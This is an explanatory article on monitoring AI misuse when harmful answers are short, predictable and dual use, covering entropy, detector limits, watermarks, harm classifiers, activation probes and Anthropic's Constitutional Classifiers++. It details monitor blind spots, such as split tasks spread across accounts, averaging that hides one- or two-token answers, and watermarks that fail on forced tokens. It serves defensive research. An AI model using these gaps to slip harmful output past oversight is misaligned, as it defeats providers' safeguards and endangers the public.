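# Monitoring AI Misuse When Harmful Answers Are Short and Predictable

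## What makes a short, predictable answer hard to monitor?

Misuse monitoring means watching how people use an AI model for signs that someone is trying to do harm with it. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run software that checks requests and answers as they pass. If the software flags something, the company may block the reply, end the conversation or send the case to a human reviewer. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar threats, lists monitoring as one of two deployment-level safeguards, alongside access control, which limits who may use a model and for what.

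Much of the research on monitoring deals with long texts, such as essays or the records of AI agents that work on a computer for hours, but dangerous help can be much shorter. A person who has nearly everything they need may lack only one line of code, one parameter or one step of a procedure, and most competent writers would word the missing piece in almost the same way. Such an answer is hard to monitor because it is short, because its wording is predictable, and because the same words may be harmless or harmful depending on who uses them. These difficulties are easy to confuse, but each can arise without the others.

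### How a language model chooses its words

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more of them (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*). At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The software then either draws the next token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

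The probabilities may sit almost entirely on one token or spread over many. Entropy measures how spread out they are. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.98 and two alternatives have 0.01 each. The likely token contributes about 0.03 bits to the entropy and each alternative about 0.07, for a total of about 0.16 bits. If 1,000 tokens are instead equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This is the highest possible entropy for 1,000 tokens, because entropy reaches its maximum of log *n* when all *n* options are equally probable (*Distribution Prompting*, 2025).

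Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts bits into an effective number of choices, which is about 1.1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, liken this figure to the number of faces on a fair die with the same uncertainty. They average it over the length of an output and call the result the branching factor. In the Llama models they tested, the training that turns a raw model into the kind of assistant people use made its output much more predictable, cutting the branching factor two- to fivefold overall and from 12 to 1.2 at the beginning of some answers.

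Low entropy is also normal in much generated text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while working on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which is close to certainty, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The most predictable tokens included word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) credits Hindle and colleagues with showing in 2012 that code is more predictable than ordinary text. This is a problem for monitoring because a short harmful answer may be a line of code.

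The entropies of successive tokens add up over an answer. Ten tokens at 0.16 bits each total 1.6 bits, equivalent to about three equally likely answers, while ten tokens at 10 bits each total 100 bits, equivalent to about 10³⁰.

### Shortness, predictability and dual use

A test of authorship gathers evidence token by token, so a ten-token answer gives it far fewer observations than a thousand-token essay. This limits the test even when the answer is hard to predict. If someone makes a harmless request for a goldfish name, the reply may be a single token out of hundreds of plausible ones. Its entropy is high, but a person might have chosen the same name, and the answer has no further tokens to help show whether a person or a model wrote it.

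A predictable, or low-entropy, answer is one whose wording the question nearly fixes, leaving little room for distinctive choices. Such an answer can be long. A model asked for the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve will write out 144 products, hardly any of which involves a choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues met this problem with their watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens. The passages in which they could not detect it were typically near-copies of human text that the model had memorised, and they note that even a simple loop that sums an array could equally have been written by a person or a machine. Wang and colleagues point out that entropy depends on the probabilities at a given point in the text, not on the word that appears there. The same word can be almost certain after one question and surprising after another, so the answer alone does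 not show how much freedom its writer had.

Dual-use information serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when a chatbot declines to help, includes a question about making fire without matches and pairs it with a camper who wants to learn survival skills. A full reply could be several pages long and take many forms, so it is neither short nor predictable, but an arsonist could use it too. Under the study's guide, human raters label a request ambiguous if it could reasonably be read as benign or malicious depending on context.

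Only some work in a sensitive field is dual use. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) treat purely defensive work, such as writing a patch, as always harmless, deploying a worm as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test set around tasks whose harm depends on their purpose. Each of its 115 groups of prompts holds one task fixed and changes only the apparent purpose, from benign to dual-use to malicious, so a difference in a model's behaviour within a group should reflect the purpose and not the topic.

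The hard cases are answers that are short, predictable and dual use. The boiling point of water, for example, is short and predictable but not dual use in any way that matters for monitoring. Different evidence helps with each property. More text from the same source helps when an answer is short, but much less when it is predictable. At 0.16 bits per token, about 62 tokens carry only as much uncertainty as one choice among 1,000 equally likely options. If an answer is truly dual use, studying its wording further will not show which use the reader has in mind.

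### What a monitor can be asked to find out

People who monitor AI systems may want to know whether a model wrote a text, whether the content is harmful, or whether the user is pursuing harm. The answers are largely independent. Models write many harmless texts, people can write harmful ones, and a user with bad intentions may receive only harmless replies.

Detectors and watermarks are meant to show whether an AI wrote a text. This matters most to outsiders, such as teachers or investigators, because a company that keeps records of its own model's output can look them up. Detectors now do very well on long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with no special training for the task, recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000. But the documents averaged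 751 words, so the result does not apply to a single line.

The main tool for monitoring harmful content is the harm classifier, a model that scores a request, an answer or both for likely harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes several ways to build one. A developer can give an ordinary language model written instructions for assessing text, train a model for the task, or use a probe, a small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity and needs little computing power. Human reviewers can decide uncertain cases. Exchange classifiers score an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

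Judging whether a user is pursuing harm requires information about the person, which can come from records of whole sessions and accounts, stateful monitors (which judge new requests in light of earlier ones) and identity checks. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the harm of a grey-zone request depends on who is asking and why, which content analysis alone cannot establish. A classifier can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user can lie. Wybitul would therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as an institutional affiliation or a professional certificate.

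OpenAI has taken a different approach to training its models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that an earlier model, which had learned to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, fully answered one request but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. They propose judging the safety of the output instead, so that a model may answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the operational detail. This is sensible when an answer can be given at different levels of detail, although Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to risky questions were often unsafe too. A one-value answer has no such levels. A model can explain in general terms why water boils, but its reply to a question about the temperature at which water boils either contains the number or does not.

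### Errors, rare events and the unit of judgement

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A company can catch more misuse by lowering the score at which the monitor flags a case, but it will then interrupt more innocent users. For this reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, cap the false positive rate and compare the recall of different monitors under that cap.

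How useful a monitor with these figures is in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful cases in all the traffic it checks. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 90 of them but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Test sets tend to hide this effect because researchers include so much misuse in them. In the main test set of Alfano and colleagues, 45% of the conversations contained something harmful.

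Computer security has long had the same problem of finding a few real attacks among many alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams silence unwanted alarms, cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly matched the rules, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Better pattern-matching would not have removed those alerts, and monitoring dual-use answers is likely to produce many like them.

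All of these rates also depend on whether a case is a single answer, a session (one continuous conversation or agent run), or an account (the registered identity, personal or corporate, under which sessions take place). If a monitor checks 100 passages in a harmless session and has an independent 1% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one false flag is about 63%. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their alarm thresholds by session, since one false flag can interrupt legitimate work and some of the harmless coding sessions in their tests ran to a million tokens. The kind of traffic also matters. With thresholds that allowed false flags on at most 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately challenging sample, their probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

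A larger unit can also reveal things that no single answer contains. In a split task, someone divides a harmful aim among several requests, each of which looks harmless alone. Similarly, someone planning a surprise party might ask about a bakery's opening hours, the time of a friend's train and the capacity of a back room, and only a person who sees all three questions will guess the plan. Pramod and colleagues define the harmful version as a set of requests that together suffice for the aim, though none does individually. The examples in their benchmark contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

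A monitor that reads the whole session has all the related requests, unless they come from several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, stress that standard monitors score one agent's context at a time, so they miss misuse that shows only across accounts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same weakness in classifiers built from instructed language models.

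None of this proves that a company must monitor accounts. Some harmful answers may be recognisable from their content even when they are short, and wider monitoring means storing more conversations and risking more false flags on innocent people. It is an empirical question whether a single output contains enough information for a monitor to act on, or whether oversight has to consider more than one output at a time.

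## Can anyone tell that a short answer came from a model?

An outsider who suspects that a model wrote a short answer can look for statistical patterns typical of machine writing or for a watermark. Both methods depend on the writer's word choices, and a short, predictable answer involves few of them.

### A ceiling on style detectors

A style detector gives each text a score and labels it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUROC. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

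Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV stands for total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that people and the model give to each possible text. Suppose people naming a goldfish choose Goldie and Bubbles equally often, while a model chooses Goldie 40% of the time and Bubbles 60%. The two differences are 0.1 each, so TV is 0.1. The best rule is to flag Bubbles, which catches 60% of the model's answers but also flags 50% of people's.

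The terms of the formula follow from the fact that, at any threshold, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. A detector that guesses has a curve along the diagonal of the plot, with an area of 1/2 under it. Raising the diagonal by TV adds TV to the area. But recall cannot exceed 100%, so we subtract the part above that level, which is a triangle with two sides of length TV and an area of TV²/2.

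If TV is 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can reach at most 11% recall. Reaching 90% recall at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better models to imitate people more closely, which would shrink TV and make detection harder. In their tests on the GPT-2 family, the estimated distance from human web text fell as the models grew.

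Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator can often collect more than one text. If the texts are independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. For a single-text distance of δ and a target AUROC of ε, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to

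(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.9, the formula gives about 230 texts, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The number rises if the texts depend on one another, as sentences on one topic do. In an experiment with real text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged texts in pairs.

The two papers concern the models of 2023, and the results of Desai and colleagues show that the optimists have been right so far about long documents. The optimists' argument helps little with a single line. The main example from Chakraborty and colleagues is a social media account with many posts, whereas one line is one sample, so the original ceiling applies to it. More samples would help only if people and models tended to word them differently, because the theorem requires δ to be above zero. If the question is what the boiling point of water is in degrees Celsius,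 δ is close to zero, and a thousand copies of "100" would not show who wrote any of them.

### Recent tests on short text

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured how quickly detection fails as text gets shorter. Janga and Zhan took encyclopedia articles, news stories and product reviews, had two small open models write passages on the same topics, and cut everything to between 10 and 200 tokens. They ran three detectors that need no training. The log-likelihood detector uses the probability that a reference model assigns to each token, and the log-rank detector uses each token's position in the model's list of predictions. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. The table shows each detector's recall at a target false positive rate of 5%.

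| Length in tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

Flagging 5% of texts at random would give a recall of 5%, so at ten tokens two of the detectors did worse than chance. Janga and Zhan also derived how long a text must be for a detector of this kind to reach a given recall. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the average human and machine scores, so halving the gap quadruples the length. For the log-likelihood detector, they estimate that 80% recall would require about 1,100 tokens.

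Short texts also upset the false positive rate. A detector's score is typically an average over tokens, and averages over few tokens vary more. If the average human score stays the same at every length, a threshold with a false positive rate of α at length n₀ has this rate at length n:

1 − Φ(z₁₋α × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z₁₋α is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. Under this formula, a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens becomes about 12% at 50 tokens. In the tests, a Binoculars threshold that Janga and Zhan chose for a 5% rate at 200 tokens flagged 29% of human texts at ten tokens. The log-likelihood detector's false positive rate instead dropped to 1% because average human scores fell sharply in short passages, but its recall also fell.

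Setting a separate threshold for each length controls the false positive rate but does not make short texts easier to recognise. Janga and Zhan therefore recommend that a detector give no verdict at lengths where its recall is too low. When they required 80% recall, this rule allowed no verdict at any length they tested. They also advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

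The detectors in these tests were fairly weak, and others do better. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) introduces one that caught 80% of machine-written texts at 256 tokens, but only 63% from the first 128 tokens of the same texts and 40% from the first 64, again with 5% false positives. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports a similar decline when student essays were cut from about 300 words to 50, and concludes that the detectors are unreliable for short-answer work.

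The best evidence that short model-written text can be identified comes from trained detectors. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), three of them reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87 on passages of only 25 characters, or about four or five words. Each had trained on passages of the same length from the same collection, drawn from the preprint server arXiv, so it could learn how people and models write in that one genre. The result shows that a few words can help identify a model's writing when they could have been phrased in many ways. A detector with an AUROC in that range may still have low recall at a strict false positive rate, and the result does not carry over to an answer that almost everyone would word alike.

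Predictable words can make detection harder. In *When Less is More* (2026), discarding 60% of tokens improved one detector's performance by more than 15%, because low-entropy tokens had blurred the difference between human and machine text. But the scores also varied more with fewer tokens left, so a detector that can discard most of a long text may need every token of a ten-token answer.

### Style in short code

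Code gives a detector fewer stylistic cues than prose does. In *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), Lee, Hong and colleagues tested six detector set-ups on short Python programs from three standard benchmarks, in which the human solutions averaged 57 tokens. AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On a benchmark of whole Python classes, with solutions averaging 352 tokens, the commercial detector GPTZero reached 0.885. The detectors in *Droid* (2025), a collection of data and tools for recognising AI-written code, also improved as the code got longer.

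In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for AI authorship in code line by line. They used small add-on modules to train one copy of a code model on human-written files and another on machine-written files, then compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to each token. Taking the ratio of these probabilities cancels much of the effect of some tokens being easy to predict. Further networks then combined the token scores with the surrounding code to judge each line, block or file.

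On an outside benchmark of code written jointly by people and models, the system's line-level AUROC was 0.589, while the best of the other methods reached 0.666. Half of the machine-written stretches there were no more than two lines long. On 19,445 files from before 2022, which should all be human work, the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of files but 17% of lines, so a user who saw only highlighted lines would see many false positives.

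Much of the evidence in code files also came from text outside the code itself, such as comments. In the main test of Xu and colleagues, scoring whole files by the token ratio caught 47% of AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate. Recall fell to 6% when they scored only the code. A bare line of code has no comments to score. Their data also contained predictable passages that were identical, byte for byte, in human and machine files. Any style detector must give identical text the same score, so it cannot tell these passages apart.

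### The green-list watermark

A watermark does not rely on natural differences in style, because the developer adds a pattern that someone with the right key can find. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which later work often uses as a baseline, the software goes through these steps for every token:

1. The model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns it into a number, and uses that number to start a random number generator.
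3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, which makes green tokens more likely.
5. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. In a text of T tokens, that means γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the text actually contains G green tokens, the test computes

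z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, with a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green, so γ = 0.5. A 16-token text in which every token is green has z = (16 − 8)/√4 = 4 and just reaches the threshold. A 400-token text needs only 60% green tokens, since z = (240 − 200)/√100 is also 4. A short text therefore needs a nearly perfect watermark, while a weak one can be enough in a long text. A 10-token text falls short even if every token is green, because its z is only 3.2. Lowering the threshold would let the detector flag such a text, but one in 1,024 writers who didn't know about the watermark would also produce ten green tokens by chance.

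These figures assume that the model is free to choose green tokens. An early version of the scheme banned red tokens, which would have forced a model to avoid "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red. The version with the constant δ avoids this because a token with a very high logit remains the most likely even without the bonus. The scheme works well in ordinary prose. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200-token news passages and detected 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages they missed had low entropy.

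### Why a forced token carries no watermark

To predict the number of green tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined a measure called spike entropy. Like ordinary entropy, it rises as the probabilities spread out. For token probabilities pₖ and a constant m, it is

S = the sum over all tokens of pₖ / (1 + m pₖ)

With α = e^δ, the constant is m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ). If the average spike entropy in a text is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

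γαT S* / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

If every token has a probability of 1, spike entropy is at its minimum, 1/(1 + m), which equals (1 + (α − 1)γ)/α by the definition of m. When we substitute this for S* in the bound, everything cancels except γT, the number expected by chance, so a larger δ makes no difference.

The same result follows without the algebra. The random split makes a forced token green or red, and the model writes it either way. A person who writes the same words produces the same colours and therefore the same z-score. If a fixed answer happens to be all green, the test will flag it no matter who wrote it.

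Nearly forced tokens are not much better for detection. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a token whose likeliest option has a probability of 98% is green about 53% of the time. At that rate, the expected z-score reaches 4 only after about 3,700 tokens.

### Giving predictable tokens less weight

Source code is hard to watermark because it is predictable and a single wrong token can break a program. Lee and colleagues give an example where the correct next word was "sum". The green-list scheme had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green one, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed. A weaker watermark would have left the program intact but been harder to detect.

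SWEET applies the green-list rule only where the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold. The detector also counts only those tokens, so its score is z = (Gₕ − γNₕ)/√(Nₕγ(1 − γ)), where Nₕ is the number of high-entropy tokens and Gₕ is the number of green ones among them. The rule therefore doesn't change the predictable parts of a program, and those parts don't weaken the test.

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with the code model StarCoder on the Python benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000. They tuned each watermark for the best detection while limiting the drop in problems solved to about 10%. At a false positive rate below 5%, SWEET caught 84% of the machine-written programs in HumanEval, 59% in MBPP and 38% in DS-1000. The ordinary green-list watermark caught 40%, 18% and 15%. In HumanEval and MBPP, SWEET perfectly separated human and machine code in programs longer than about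 70 tokens.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a detector called EWD in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*. It gives each token a weight that rises with its spike entropy, rather than either counting the token fully or ignoring it. A fully determined token has a weight of zero. EWD changes only the detector, so it works on text from the ordinary green-list scheme. The table shows the recall of three detectors on the same watermarked programs, all at least 15 tokens long.

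| Detector | HumanEval, 1% false positives | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 41% | 12% | 35% |
| SWEET | 46% | 67% | 41% | 65% |
| EWD | 47% | 69% | 57% | 74% |

Both methods help because a long program contains some real choices, such as variable names, among many forced tokens. The detector has to find those choices and ignore the rest. In a theoretical example from Lu and colleagues, a 200-token text with low entropy has only 24 tokens above SWEET's threshold. Equal weighting would miss about 84% of such texts, SWEET 42% and EWD 33%. A ten-token answer with the same mix would have about one token above the threshold.

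If an answer has no free tokens, neither method can produce a score for it. Nₕ is then zero in SWEET, and all the weights are zero in EWD, so the formula for z becomes 0/0 in both.

Outsiders face a further difficulty because the detector has to run a language model on the text, preferably with the original question, to work out how predictable each token was. On MBPP, EWD's F1 score, which combines recall with the accuracy of the flags, fell from 0.83 to 0.60 when Lu and colleagues replaced the original question with a generic one. Someone who finds a single line of code will rarely know what question produced it. Knowing the question would help to measure how much choice the writer had, but if the question left none, the measurement would only confirm that the answer had no room for a watermark.

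### Undetectable watermarks

The green-list scheme changes word probabilities, which can lower text quality and may let outsiders notice the pattern. Christ, Gunn and Zamir introduced a stricter standard, under which nobody without the key can feasibly tell watermarked output from ordinary output, even after many queries. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reviews and extends this work.

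The watermarking software replaces the randomness that a model already uses to choose words. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. Ordinary software in effect tosses a coin, while the watermarking software takes the next bit from a secret sequence that looks random to anyone without the key. The model still picks each word half of the time, so its writing does not change. Someone with the key can check whether the choices in a text follow the sequence.

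The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir works even when entropy is very low, but it needs a large block of the text to stay unchanged. Christ and Gunn later addressed this weakness with pseudorandom codes. Such a code produces strings that look random but contain hidden redundancy, like the error-correcting codes that let a scratched disc play. A person with the key can recognise the string even after some symbols have changed. The redundancy also helps with predictable tokens. When only one token is likely, it will often disagree with the code, and the detector can treat the disagreement as one more error.

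The robust schemes need enough entropy because too many errors would hide the signal. According to Mazor and colleagues, without strong assumptions about the model's output, earlier schemes of this kind generally required a constant fraction of the tokens in a long stretch to have entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 16 bits, the entropy of choosing a token uniformly at random. Few tokens in normal writing have entropy close to that.

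Mazor and colleagues reduce the requirement to a single bit per token, whatever the size of the vocabulary, and only a fixed fraction of the tokens must meet it. Each of these tokens must be about as uncertain as a coin toss, while the rest can be fully predictable. The watermark survives when nearly half the tokens are randomly replaced, provided that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as researchers believe. The weaker requirement makes the entropy problem much smaller. A long program in which one token in ten is a choice between two equally good words could in principle carry a robust, undetectable watermark.

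The guarantee still applies only to sufficiently long text, and no watermark design could remove that condition entirely. Suppose a question has N equally likely answers and people choose among them as the model does. An undetectable watermark cannot make any answer more common overall, but its key can determine which answer the model gives on a particular occasion. At best, the model always gives the answer the key selects, and the detector flags only that answer. A person who has never used the model will still give that answer, and be flagged, one time in N.

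If there are three plausible answers, the best possible watermark thus wrongly flags a third of the people who answer on their own. With 500 plausible goldfish names, it flags one person in 500, which might be good enough for a hint but not for an accusation. A false positive rate of one in 65,536, the rate for 16 green tokens out of 16, requires 16 bits of choice. At one bit per ten tokens, that takes 160 tokens, and more in practice because the watermark needs redundancy to survive editing. A watermark that distorts the model's choices can beat this limit only by steering the model towards answers it would otherwise rarely give, which are wrong if the question has one correct answer.

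### What a match would prove

Even if a test of origin were perfect, a positive result would be weak evidence of misuse. A watermark appears in any text that a model writes with enough length and freedom in word choice, whether it is a soup recipe or dangerous instructions.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the text may come from a model without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all major models use it. They also show that outsiders can learn to imitate some watermarks, so a positive result doesn't always prove where the text came from.

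In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed a more direct method, in which providers store every model output in a database and search it for passages that resemble a suspect text. This needs no watermark and does not change the model's writing. A search can also lead to the conversation in which the answer appeared, which is more useful to an investigator than knowing only that some model wrote it. However, a provider cannot find outputs it has already deleted, and Sadasivan and colleagues warn that storing users' conversations could seriously harm their privacy.

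A close match is strong evidence that a long, distinctive text went through the model, but the model may not have composed it. A user may have pasted in someone else's work and asked for a new version. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the database would then contain a near-copy of the human original, and the search would wrongly flag the original as machine-written.

With short answers, chance matches become the main problem. Suppose a provider has answered 10,000 requests for a goldfish name, and 500 names are equally popular. Each name will appear in about 20 of those conversations, even if the suspect thought of it unaided. Dates or other outside evidence might narrow the list. Searching the provider's conversations for the boiling point of water would return almost every user who had ever asked for it, and the suspect might have read the number in a textbook.

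## Can a classifier judge one short answer harmful?

Unlike a watermark detector, a harm classifier does not have to establish who chose the words, so it can work even when the writer had no choice. If a question has only one possible answer and that answer is dangerous, a classifier can learn to flag it every time, even though the answer has zero entropy. But something in the content or context must separate harmful uses from harmless ones. Some one-line answers meet this condition, though not all long ones do.

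### Scoring the request, the answer or both

An input classifier scores the user's request before the model replies. It can block a harmful answer before the model writes any of it, but it has to predict what the answer would be. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how well a request predicts the reply. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another model label the replies. About half of the prompts were already labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Part of the gap between malicious prompts and harmful replies arises because some of the source collections used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override a model's instructions.

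An output classifier scores the answer. Chat services usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the classifier scores each token or small batch of tokens as it appears, and the software cuts the reply off if the score crosses a threshold. A short answer on its own contains little information for the classifier to score. "100" might be the boiling point of water, a speed limit or a test result, and a classifier that receives only the answer must give it the same score whichever it is.

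An exchange classifier avoids this problem because it also receives the request. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on their labelled exchanges and compared their precision, the share of flags that are correct, with and without the reply. Four had a precision of 46% to 49% from the prompt alone and 58% to 64% with the reply. The fifth, a version of the open classifier Llama Guard 3, went from 7% to 75%. All five were trained on complete exchanges, so a classifier trained only on prompts might do better without the reply.

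A classifier given both the prompt and the reply may still judge only the prompt. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe an open classifier that gives every token of a reply a probability of harm, with the prompt as context. In its first training set, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could score well by judging only the prompt. To check for this, they wrote one safe and one harmful reply to each of 332 prompts. The classifier flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

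Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more replies, in which each safe reply had a harmful counterpart to the same prompt. They averaged the copy's weights with the original's. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, but the improved version still missed 19.5% of harmful replies and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier classifier from the same company, screens requests. Its training data pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary but have a different aim. Its smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. This training can teach a classifier not to rely on alarming words, as long as the difference in aim shows somewhere in the request.

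### Using the model's internal activations

Probes are cheap because they use numbers that the main model has already computed, so no second language model has to run on every exchange. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

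p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

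Scores for single tokens are noisy, so developers usually combine them over several tokens. This makes false alarms rarer but can hide a short harmful answer. If nine tokens of an ordinary question score 0.05 each and a one-token answer scores 0.95, their plain average is only 0.14. Lenin and colleagues warn that a rule requiring a long run of high scores cannot flag a very short answer, and that this fault is hard to see in benchmark results because most test sets contain few such answers. They therefore stop the reply after one token with a very high score, or two in a row with fairly high scores. But their multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

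### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed public account of a deployed exchange classifier comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution, checked inputs and outputs separately. Anthropic reports that they increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Further red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard in order to improve it, found exchanges that neither check could judge properly because the harm was clear only from the request and the answer together.

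Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring the whole exchange as the answer grows. To compare the designs, they invited red-teamers to look for a method that would make the protected model answer eight dangerous questions in detail. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. It worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

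The exchange classifier was harder to break but used 50% more computing power than the separate checks. To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier scored all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one, and only the larger one could refuse a request. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggered another check, that stage could be fairly inaccurate.

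In the final system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces the small classifier. When an exchange scores above the probe's threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system decides using a weighted sum of the two scores. The probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

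| System | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
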